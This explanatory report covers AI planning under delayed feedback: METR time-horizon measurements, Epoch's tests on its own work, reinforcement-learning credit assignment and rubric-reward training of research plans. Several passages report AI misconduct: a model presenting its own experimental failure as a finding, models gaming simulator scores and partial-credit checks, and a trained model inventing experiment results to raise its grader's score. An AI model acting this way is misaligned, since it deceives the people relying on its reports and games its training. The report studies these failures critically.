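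| Time people need | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 8 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 5 |
| 16 hours | 10 | 2 |

The best fit is *h* = 4 hours and *k* = 1, so the model's horizon is four hours. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, is only one hour.

If the model had solved four of the 16-hour tasks instead of two, its horizon would have been about 6.5 hours, but its 80% horizon would have dropped from 60 minutes to about 42, because a flatter curve would fit best. A few long tasks can change the result a lot. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models in late 2025.

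METR's time horizons measure hours of work, not the delay before feedback, so a long horizon is not the same as skill at long-range planning. The head of the medical research group might need two full days of reading and calculation to choose between programmes A and B. By METR's measure that would be a 16-hour task, the same as a large software repair. A programmer can test the repair dozens of times along the way, but nobody can check the choice of programme for three years.

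METR's original tasks all had automatic scoring. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of other ways they differed from real work: few required economising on a limited resource, a single mistake seldom ruined the whole attempt, and little changed unless the model acted. Under these conditions a model can run its program, read the error message and try again. It still has to do some planning, since a program that takes a person two days to write has many parts that must fit together, but retrying can make up for a good deal of bad planning.

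### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 94% of the tasks that take people between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. Its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks of under four minutes therefore added almost no information. Only the longest tasks could still show how good it was, and there were few of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that METR had often guessed the human times for long tasks instead of measuring them. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

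In November METR published results from an enlarged suite that adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6months, which would make them ten times as long after a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

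The rapid growth is better established than the number of hours. METR's original analysis treated the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62.

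How long a task takes also depends heavily on how familiar the person is with it. Witkin cites METR's comparison on problems from its own software, where the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders whose times METR normally uses. If familiarity saves more time on long tasks than on short ones, the true growth would be slower too. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced a different bias by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people.

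Doubling the time a task takes people doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Increasing the length of task a system can handle from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a developer than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

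### Tasks from inside AI companies

AI companies can also count how often their agents finish the work that employees give them. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to the company's November 2026 figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). On the curve from the example, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 90% of three-hour tasks, or about 80% if the curve were flatter. The 46% and the 27-hour horizon may not describe the same model, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

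*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons and finds that those inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on a separate index, and because 80% horizons are sensitive to the slope of the curve, as in the example. But even a much smaller ratio would make METR's 27-hour figure a poor guide to what a model can do in an office.

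A lack of quick checks is probably only part of the reason. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), even though code is usually easy to test. Real coding tasks may be harder than METR's for other reasons, such as unwritten requirements or old code that the agent has to understand first.

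### Designing an evaluation

METR's update also included tasks that depend on human judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to score. The designer has to choose an ability worth measuring, foresee how a system might pass without having it, and keep the cost reasonable. This is much closer to planning with poor feedback than repairing software is, because a badly designed evaluation can produce believable numbers for months before anyone notices the flaw.

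*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true only if a design can clear METR's bar without being one its researchers would use.

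Newsroom America doesn't report how many designs METR's staff reviewed. If they rejected ten out of ten, the models might still produce a useful design about a quarter of the time, but if they rejected a hundred out of a hundred, the true rate is unlikely to be above 3%. Either way, the staff were judging whether they would want to use an evaluation, not whether it had worked.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Planners also have to judge arguments when no experiment can settle a question in time, though this is only one part of planning. For example, the research group may have to decide whether evidence from one disease is a good reason to expect a marker in another. Philosophical arguments are a hard test because there is no answer to look up. The "correct" scores presumably come from human experts, so a model may lose points for reasoning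 badly or just for disagreeing with them.

Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. The speed of improvement is difficult to measure because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no natural unit, unlike a move from one hour to 27 hours. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

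### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

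Epoch scored the work with rubrics it would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't mean being 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier ones.

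In the research tasks, the models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra was testing other models and set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

This example includes both a planning error and a failure to learn from feedback. The planning error was the choice of limit, and an experienced researcher might have made the same mistake. But a pilot is meant to expose such mistakes, and more than a fifth of the runs came back empty, which strongly suggested a problem. In a slow project, where later steps build on the pilot, misreading its results could do far more damage than the original error.

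Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Epoch's staff graded the work by hand and gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models score about the same on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so their benchmark scores gave no reason to expect this gap.

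Hong found that in research work the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the most important findings. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference may be the most serious fault for planning with poor feedback. A planner who can't see results has to improve a plan by writing several versions and comparing them, which doesn't help much if the planner can't recognise the better version. The preference might also explain why the models stuck with their first attempts, although Hong's results don't establish that.

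### How far to trust the verdicts

Epoch's eleven tasks cover five areas, or about two per area, so its evidence on planning research comes from very few projects. One unusual project could change a model's result. The average across all areas is somewhat steadier, but it includes chart design, which has little to do with planning.

The choice of tasks also affects the headline result. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. That is sensible for a test of what remains to be automated, but an organisation that drops tasks once models can do them will keep finding that models fail at the rest. The scores on the remaining tasks are more informative than the fact that no model passed any.

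Graders who know their own house style may also mark down work that another organisation would accept. Claude Fable 5.1 lost to an Epoch designer partly because its graphic was cluttered and the designer's was simple, but a different publisher might like a dense graphic. The objection is weaker for the pilot experiment, because reading empty answers as a finding would be a mistake at any organisation. It would help to have outsiders grade work by models and employees without knowing which was which.

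The standard is high. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did, but not as well as an employee. A small company that can't afford an expert might be happy with such work. METR's staff may also hold evaluations to a high standard, since they design them for a living.

It is less clear whether the test's conditions were fair. A new employee can ask a colleague what a good research proposal looks like and usually gets comments on a first draft. The models had one attempt and nobody to ask, so their scores probably understate what they could do as part of a team. The speed with which METR's engineers fixed their own software shows how much context can matter, even for skilled people. But someone planning a three-year programme also gets one attempt, and often works without anyone who knows the answer, so the test's conditions are quite realistic for that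 kind of planning.

### Planning or taste?

A research proposal can fail because the question isn't worth asking or because the planned steps won't answer it. Researchers often call the ability to choose good questions "taste". Taste helps in choosing a plan, but someone with excellent taste may still write unworkable plans, and a single grade for a proposal mixes taste with planning ability.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) separate choosing a question from designing a study. Their test, SnyderBench, compares AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Epoch found nearly the opposite, as its models proposed promising directions but weak experiments. Different standards may explain the conflict. A direction that seems promising to Epoch can still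 be less interesting than one that made a scholar's reputation. Many political science studies also apply a familiar method to existing data, whereas Epoch's models had to settle practical details such as how much text to allow.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tests only how well a model chooses between proposals. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which the researchers were confident, and estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

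With 92 pairs, chance could move the model's figure by about ten points either way, so the model may be no better than a coin toss and is probably worse than the researchers. This is more striking because the benchmark leaves out the cases on which people found it hardest to agree. But nobody carried out the proposals, and Si and colleagues found that experts' ratings of research ideas were a poor guide to the results. TASTE therefore can't rule out that the model is sometimes right when it disagrees with the researchers.

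Epoch's InnovationEval has AI agents carry out a whole research project, so that the assessment doesn't rely on opinion. The agents had to find a new way of training AI models that would match the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. They had never seen the paper that introduced the technique. They used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the technique's gains (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026).

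The agents could measure their progress as they worked, so a lack of feedback can't fully explain the poor result. But the test compares their results with a single technique that Epoch knew had worked. Most human research projects would also fall far short of a successful published one. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same question, budget and deadline.

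## How are AI systems trained when reward is late or rare?

An AI system can attempt the same task thousands of times from the same starting point, so it can learn from results that would be too rare to teach a person much. Most training of this kind uses a policy gradient, a rule for adjusting the numbers inside a model, θ, after each attempt:

θ ← θ + η × (*R* − *b*) × Σₜ ∇ log π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*)

*R* is the final reward, and *b* is a baseline, roughly the reward the model usually gets on this task. π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took in situation *sₜ*, and ∇ log π is the direction to change θ to make that action more likely. The sum covers every step of the attempt, and η is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment. The rule makes every action in the attempt more likely if the reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

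The same factor, *R* − *b*, multiplies every step, so after a success that took 200 steps, the update also reinforces any mistakes among them. Training eventually corrects this because mistakes are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, but it needs more attempts when each has more steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, cites software agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (pieces of words) per attempt. If a wrong command at turn 3 makes an attempt fail, the update can penalize dozens of correct later actions as heavily as the mistake.

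### When every attempt fails

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has become the standard method for language models. Its baseline is the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task, often eight. Each attempt's advantage, which replaces *R* − *b*, is its reward minus that average, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

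If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125. Before the division, the success has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has an advantage of −0.125. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of eight that provide no signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
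| 10% | 43% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

Success rates easily fall this low on long tasks, because a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes only about 1% of 90-step tasks. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports that only about 0.2% of attempts were usable for training when just the final outcome was rewarded, compared with about 95% under its proposed method.

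*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of problems on which all its attempts failed. This correlation doesn't show that a lack of training signal held the model back, since a weaker model fails more problems anyway.

Larger groups help slowly. At a 1% success rate, every attempt in a group of 64 fails about 53% of the time. DAPO resamples groups in which all attempts get the same reward, according to *EP-GRPO* (2026). This keeps useless attempts from diluting the update, but it can't help with a task that the model never solves.

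### Earlier ways to assign credit

Reinforcement learning had this problem long before language models. The simplest remedy is discounting, which gives an action less credit the longer the reward takes to follow. With a discount of 0.99 per step, an action 100 steps before the reward gets 37% of the full credit, and one 500 steps before gets less than 1%. This works where the effects of actions fade quickly. But for the medical research group, it would give the least credit to the choice of programme A, the most important decision of the three years.

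Another remedy is a critic, a second network trained to predict the final reward from the situation at each step. If the predicted chance of success rises from 40% to 60% after an action, the action can get a credit of 0.2 long before the task ends. But the critic is trained on finished attempts, so it needs many of them, including some successful ones.

Hindsight relabelling treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. Suppose a robot is meant to push a block to one spot but leaves it at another. The training program changes the recorded goal to the spot where the block ended up, so the attempt becomes a correct example of pushing a block there. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), found that it worked better with a plain reward for success than with extra reward for getting closer. *Hindsight Task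 Relabelling* (2021) explains that the substituted goals start out easy and tend to move towards the real ones as the robot improves.

The method struggles when the real goal is very far from the start, because random exploration almost never gets near it. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the system then learns only from failures. The substitute goal must also be worth achieving. A research group that fails to find a blood test may have built an excellent archive of blood samples, but practice at building archives won't necessarily help it find a test.

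*RUDDER* (2018) moves the final reward back to the steps that predict it. A network predicts an attempt's total reward from the record of its steps, and the method credits each step with its contribution to that prediction. If picking up a key early in a game raises the predicted reward, the agent gets credit for that step immediately, even though it opens the door much later. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than several standard methods.

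A step can predict success without causing it. For example, well-funded programmes may both hire more statisticians and succeed more often, and a network trained on their records would then credit the hiring. Zhang shows that it is sometimes impossible to tell from records of actions and rewards whether an action helped or did harm, because the records could be identical in either case. The surest check is to replay the same situation with different actions, which is possible in a game but not in a hospital.

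### Comparing actions at the same point

Such comparisons sometimes arise by chance with language-model agents, because eight attempts at the same task often pass through the same situation, such as one page of search results in an online shop. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), Feng, Xue and colleagues collect all the actions the model took in that situation and compare what followed.

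In one of their examples, an attempt opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. Another attempt clicks on the next page of results and never finds the item. With a discount of 0.95 per step and a reward of 1 for the purchase, the returns are:

- open the right item: 0.95
- open the wrong item: 0.86
- go to the next page: 0

The average is 0.60, so the actions get advantages of about +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. This ranks the actions correctly, but opening the wrong item still gets positive credit because the attempt recovered from it. If the other six attempts in a group of eight all open the right item straight away, the average rises to 0.83 and the advantage for opening the wrong item falls to about +0.02.

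The method, GiGPO, adds this credit to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks of up to 50 steps each. The model succeeded 91% of the time after training with GiGPO, compared with 78% after training with GRPO. The extra calculation added about half a second to a training round of about six minutes.

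Over 65% of situations in ALFWorld came up more than once, but hardly any would in a long research project. Feng and colleagues expect GiGPO to do no worse than GRPO even when situations rarely repeat. However, *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, a small model answered 34% correctly after training with GRPO and only 13% after training with GiGPO.

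One method has the model help to assign credit. When the record of its work gets too long, the model writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that provided important evidence. A program then compares these citations across attempts at the same question. A search gets extra credit if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite it, and a larger penalty if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it. A search that both kinds of attempt cite gets no extra credit.

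Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent answers difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The model took about 39 turns per question and got 47.0% right, compared with 33.3% when trained with GRPO. Part of the gain came from writing summaries, since a method that also used summaries but gave every turn equal credit reached 36.9%. The best competing method reached 41.4%, but the test had only 83 questions, so the difference is fewer than five questions.

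Without the penalties, accuracy on the same test fell to 34.9%. A smaller model trained without them kept searching and failed to settle on an answer, probably because it had learned to earn the extra credit for cited searches.

Credit for single steps is finer-grained than credit for whole attempts, but noisier, because each estimate rests on fewer comparisons. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore mixes the two in proportions that vary by step.

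It isn't clear that these gains reflect better planning. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a model before and after training. The untrained model gave the trained model's individual actions about the same probability as its own, but it was extremely unlikely to produce a full successful sequence of them. Training may therefore have taught the model to combine good actions it could already produce, which could reflect better planning, steadier execution, or both.

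### Rewarding partial progress

Engineers can also reward a model for completing part of a task. The most detailed recent example is T1, an agent from the Chinese company Tencent. T1 types commands into a Linux computer. A task might be to find which of several hundred changes to a program introduced a fault, repair the fault and prove that the repair works. An attempt can involve more than 300 rounds of commands.

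In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave each training task a set of automatic checks and set the reward to the number passed divided by 20. An attempt that passes seven of twelve checks earns 0.35, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would give it zero. The reward still comes only at the end of the attempt, so a critic has to spread the credit over the steps.

Yang and colleagues started from a version of Qwen3.5-122B that had already learned from examples. Training on 15,000 tasks raised its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate set of 89 tasks, from 49.4% to 64.0%, a gain of about 13 tasks. The final figure is slightly inflated because they tested the model on this benchmark throughout training and reported the best result. On a benchmark with longer tasks, the average score rose from 23.6 to 27.9.

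An earlier run that rewarded only complete success never got above 47.2%. But it started from a weaker model and used different tasks, so it doesn't show how much the partial rewards contributed. A trial of GRPO is a better comparison because it used the same tasks, reward and amount of hardware. It scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 rounds of training, while the main run reached 56.2% after 10. Yang and colleagues describe two drawbacks of GRPO besides the missing signal. It repeats each long task several times, so it can cover fewer different tasks, and no group is complete until its slowest attempt finishes.

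A model can collect partial rewards without getting closer to the goal. When Yang and colleagues experimented with a smaller model, its attempts kept getting longer because a longer attempt could pass more checks. They didn't see this in the main run. They also used a language model to screen the training tasks for faults such as hidden requirements and checks too weak to show that the goal had been met. It rejected 5,847 of 15,000 tasks on the first pass.

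Accurate checks can still reward a flawed programme if they all count equally. If the research group's four predictions had each carried the same reward, programme A would have earned three-quarters of the maximum even though its marker was useless.

T1 also shows how a training system can lose the attempts most useful for training. To avoid waiting, the software starts more attempts than required and cancels the slowest. In one round it cancelled 48 of 561 attempts, and the hardest kinds of task were overrepresented among them. A funder that judged its methods only by the projects that finished early would have the same bias.

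### Starting near the goal or with short tasks

A model that never completes a task from the beginning may still manage the last few steps. Carlos Florensa and colleagues used this idea in 2017, starting a system near its goal and gradually moving the start back. Du, Liu and colleagues apply it to language-model agents in *Depth Before Breadth* (2026). They take a record of a successful attempt, such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cupboard, and begin training with the clean plate already in front of the cupboard. Once the model succeeds reliably from there, they move the start a few steps earlier.

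This also makes credit easier to assign, because the model needs only a few new actions to reach a point from which it has already learned to continue. From each new starting point, the model tries several short sequences of actions, then makes several attempts to finish the task from where each sequence ended. Actions that lead to places from which it finishes more often get more credit.

After this training, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 96% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 91% for GiGPO and 78% for GRPO. Du and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers. They tested a single trained model three times, which doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

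The larger limitation is that the method needs a successful attempt to copy. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) similarly gives the model the beginning of a reference solution to a hard reasoning problem, so someone must already have solved it. Programme A has no solution to copy, because nobody has yet found the blood test it is looking for.

Training can instead begin with short tasks and make them longer. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, chained school maths problems together so that the answer to one supplied a number for the next. They rewarded only the final answer. One copy of Qwen2.5-3B practised on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Other copies got the same amount of training without the gradual increase:

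| Training | Correct on chains of five |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed together | 0.0% |
| Gradually longer chains | 9.8% |

Motwani and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified mathematical model. The number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the length of the chain if training starts at full length, but only in proportion to the length if each stage starts once the model has nearly mastered the previous one. In practice the gain was modest, since even the best copy failed on nine chains out of ten.

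Practice on single problems was not enough for long chains. The untrained model solved 83% of single problems, so if its errors were independent, it should have solved about 39% of five-problem chains. It solved only 3.6%, which suggests that long chains also require other skills, such as keeping track of earlier answers.

Lengthening tasks gradually also saves money, because long attempts are expensive. *Long-MDR* (2026) does this for research agents that take more than 75 turns, because they make poor use of long attempts early in training.

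Short tasks can also teach habits that fail on long ones. In the simulated service company, investing in skilled staff paid off only later, so a model that began with two-quarter games would learn to keep labour cheap and have to unlearn this when the games got longer. Chained maths problems don't carry this risk, because the right answer to each problem is the same however long the chain is.

### Practising in a simulator

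A simulator can give a model far more experience than real life can. *Odysseus* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, to play the video game Super Mario Land. A game can take more than 100 turns, and training used tens of millions of turns. A person making one decision every working day would need about 40,000 years to make ten million.

Shi and colleagues trained a game-playing model using a small critic that estimates the value of the situation at each turn. On a difficult stretch of the first level, this worked much better than GRPO with the same amount of practice. After training, the model got 5.6 times as far through the levels as before, though on average it still covered only about two-thirds of a level. But the model earned reward at every turn for moving forward, so its feedback was never late. The experiment is therefore good evidence that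 critics help over long sequences, but much weaker evidence that they help when feedback is delayed.

A simulator that leaves something out can teach a model to exploit the omission. Training on the CEO-Bench score, for example, could teach a model to let its customers leave before the final day, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. A simulator can also get delays wrong. If simulated customers leave a month after a product falls behind, but real ones take six months, a model trained in the simulator may start treating neglect of the product as harmless before real customers have had time to leave.

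Some facts are missing because nobody knows them. To simulate programme A, engineers would have to specify whether the disease leaves a trace in the blood before symptoms appear. They could build some simulated worlds where it does and others where it doesn't, and a model might learn to check early which is true. They would still have to guess how common to make each kind, and a wrong guess could make the model too cautious or too bold.

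### When there is no result

Training on the real outcomes of a three-year research programme would be very slow. To use GRPO with groups of eight, a laboratory would need eight research groups to start the same programme from the same position, and would then wait three years for one update, by which time the model would be obsolete. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-tool company Cursor, lists better use of longer-term training signals as future work, even though results in software come much sooner.

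If the result never arrives, none of these methods works. A critic has no result to learn to predict, there is no reward to move back to earlier steps, and the eight attempts have no scores to compare. Engineers who want to train a model on choices like the one between programmes A and B have to reward something else, such as a good score on a rubric or an expert's approval.

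## Can AI be trained on plans that are never carried out?

A PhD supervisor can find faults in a student's research plan before the student runs any experiments. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) automated this kind of criticism and used it to train a language model. Other language models extracted thousands of research problems, and a rubric for each, from published papers.

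### From a paper to a reward

The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads a paper and writes up to three research goals. For each goal it also writes a reference solution and 15 criteria that a good plan should meet.
2. A second model picks the best goal from each paper and cuts its criteria to ten.
3. The model in training sees only the goal, and writes a plan of at most 750 words.
4. A grader, which is a frozen copy of the model from before training, marks the plan with the criteria and the reference solution in view.

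For each criterion, the grader lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan breaks. The guidelines ask, for example, whether the plan is specific, whether it overlooks a serious flaw, and whether a cheaper approach would do as well. The plan meets the criterion only if the list is empty. The reward is:

reward = criteria met / number of criteria − penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan is too long or lacks the required format, and 0 otherwise. A plan that meets six of ten criteria therefore earns 0.6, or −0.4 if it runs to 800 words. Goel and colleagues added the length limit because plans grew much longer in early experiments. Longer plans meet more criteria by chance and benefit from AI graders' bias towards length.

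Even a copy of the untrained model can be a useful grader, because the criteria work like an answer key.

The main model was Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model with public weights. It was trained with GRPO, generating eight plans for each goal. One version was trained on 6,872 goals from machine-learning conference papers, and others were trained on medical papers and on preprints from eight quantitative subjects.

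### One plan under three graders

One of the test goals is to create a system that automatically improves the documentation of software tools that AI agents use, such as a weather service. This documentation is often incomplete or wrong. The system would learn what to fix from how language models use the tools.

Before training, the model proposed recording every use of a tool, looking for mismatches with the documentation and rewriting the faulty parts. After training, it proposed something similar, but added a small model that tries out each tool and records what happens. For the final evaluation, Goel and colleagues replaced the training grader with three stronger ones, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

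| Criterion | Plan before training | Plan after training |
|---|---|---|
| Needs no manual work | Claude passes it, the others fail it | All pass it |
| Learns by trial and error | All fail it | All pass it |
| Explores a wide variety of uses | All fail it | All fail it |
| Stops editing when successive versions barely differ | All fail it | All fail it |
| Criteria met out of ten (Claude, GPT-5, Gemini) | 4, 2, 2 | 6, 5, 5 |

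The trial-and-error step is an improvement because a system that only watches agents will never find the problem if the documentation describes a feature so badly that no agent tries it. The first plan also claimed to need no human labelling, but it relied on a program trained on edits that people had labelled. GPT-5 and Gemini identified this contradiction, but Claude did not.

The failure on the stopping rule is harder to interpret. As a safeguard, the trained model's plan would adopt an edit only if a trial showed that it raised the success rate by more than 5%. But the criterion required the stopping rule in the reference solution. Nobody has compared the two rules, so the plan may have lost the mark because its rule was worse or only because it was different.

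### What the experts preferred

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans that the model wrote for 100 goals before and after training. Three experts judged each pair of plans, with 45 minutes for each judgement, or 225 hours in all. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of ten, compared with 7.3 for the untrained model's plans.

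| Question to the experts | Chose the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which investigates more thoroughly? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, without needless complexity? | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more thorough but also more complicated. Goel and colleagues suggest that researchers can remove the unnecessary steps. This is reasonable if the researcher knows which steps are unnecessary, but a student following the plan might not know.

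All three experts agreed on 33 goals, and on 31 of those they chose the trained model's plan. We would expect similar numbers if each expert independently had a 70% chance of choosing the trained model's plan, whatever the goal. All three would then choose it on about 34 of 100 goals (0.7³) and reject it on about three (0.3³). The study is therefore good evidence that experts prefer the trained model's plans on average, but little evidence that they agree on which particular plans are better.

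Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the 73.4% who expected better results were making a prediction. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas that experts had rated, the ratings were a poor guide to the results.

### Other fields

For medicine and the other subjects, Goel and colleagues relied on the three AI graders. The share of criteria met, averaged over these graders, rose from 25.6% to 31.4% for machine learning, from 27.3% to 30.6% for the preprints and from 39.6% to 45.0% for medicine. These are relative gains of 12% to 22%. One passage in the paper gives 10% to 15%, but the full results support the higher range. GPT-5 met 46.5% of the machine-learning criteria without any such training.

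Training in one field also helped in others. The model trained on medical papers improved by about 15% on machine-learning goals and 17% on the preprints, where it beat the model trained on preprints. Goel and colleagues conclude that the models learned what makes research plans good in general. But the training used the same seven guidelines in every field, so the models could also have learned what graders reward.

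A second test makes the medical result less certain. Goel and colleagues showed each grader two medical plans and asked which was better overall. GPT-5 chose the trained model's plan 61% of the time and Gemini chose it 69% of the time. Claude chose it only 29% of the time, even though it had also given the trained model higher marks on the criteria. Claude's choice deserves less weight because it matched the human experts' majority on machine-learning plans only half the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5. Without medical experts, though, we can't tell which grader is right about medicine.

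### More training, worse plans

Early in training, a model can usually increase its reward most easily by writing better plans. Once it has made the easy improvements, it may gain more from adding features that raise the grader's score without improving the plan. This proxy score then keeps rising after true quality has peaked, which researchers call over-optimisation. When a plan has already reached a 750-word limit, each sentence that only raises the score takes the place of one that could have explained a step.

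Goel and colleagues looked for this by also having Claude 4 Sonnet score the plans during training. Claude's scores didn't affect the reward, so the model wasn't trained to raise them. Both graders' scores rose until about step 120, after which only the training grader's kept rising. On cost and effort, Claude's scores fell during training while the training grader's rose. Goel and colleagues therefore used the machine-learning model from step 100 for their main results.

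The plan for improving tool documentation shows what can go wrong:

| Training step | Criteria met, according to Claude |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 10 |
| 40 | 3 of 10 |
| 100 | 6 of 10 |
| 180 | 2 of 10 |
| 260 | 1 of 10 |

By step 180, the plan included results from experiments that nobody had run, such as a 41% gain in the documentation's accuracy over six months. By step 260, it contained a claim that the system had cut tool failures by 34% across more than 30 million uses. Goel and colleagues suspect that the training grader treated these invented figures as a sign of detail. This is one plan, and its score can change by a few points for other reasons, but the example fits the pattern in the average scores.

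A supervisor would immediately reject a plan with invented results, but a plausible, useless control experiment would be much harder to notice. It might fool both Claude and the training grader, in which case both scores would keep rising without revealing the problem. A company training the most capable model also has no stronger model to use as a check. Goel and colleagues say that human experts would then have to do the checking.

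### Criteria that the question doesn't give away

A model can also earn reward by repeating the question. For example, the goal about tool documentation asks for a fully automated system, and one criterion is that the system must be fully automated. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check what share of the criteria could be inferred from the question alone. The share was 31% for Goel and colleagues' machine learning rubrics and 34% for their preprint rubrics.

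Wang and colleagues reduced this share to 3.7% by drawing the question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experiments. A language model then proposes ten criteria based on the question alone and another ten based on both the question and the answer. After duplicates are removed, the ten most important criteria form the rubric.

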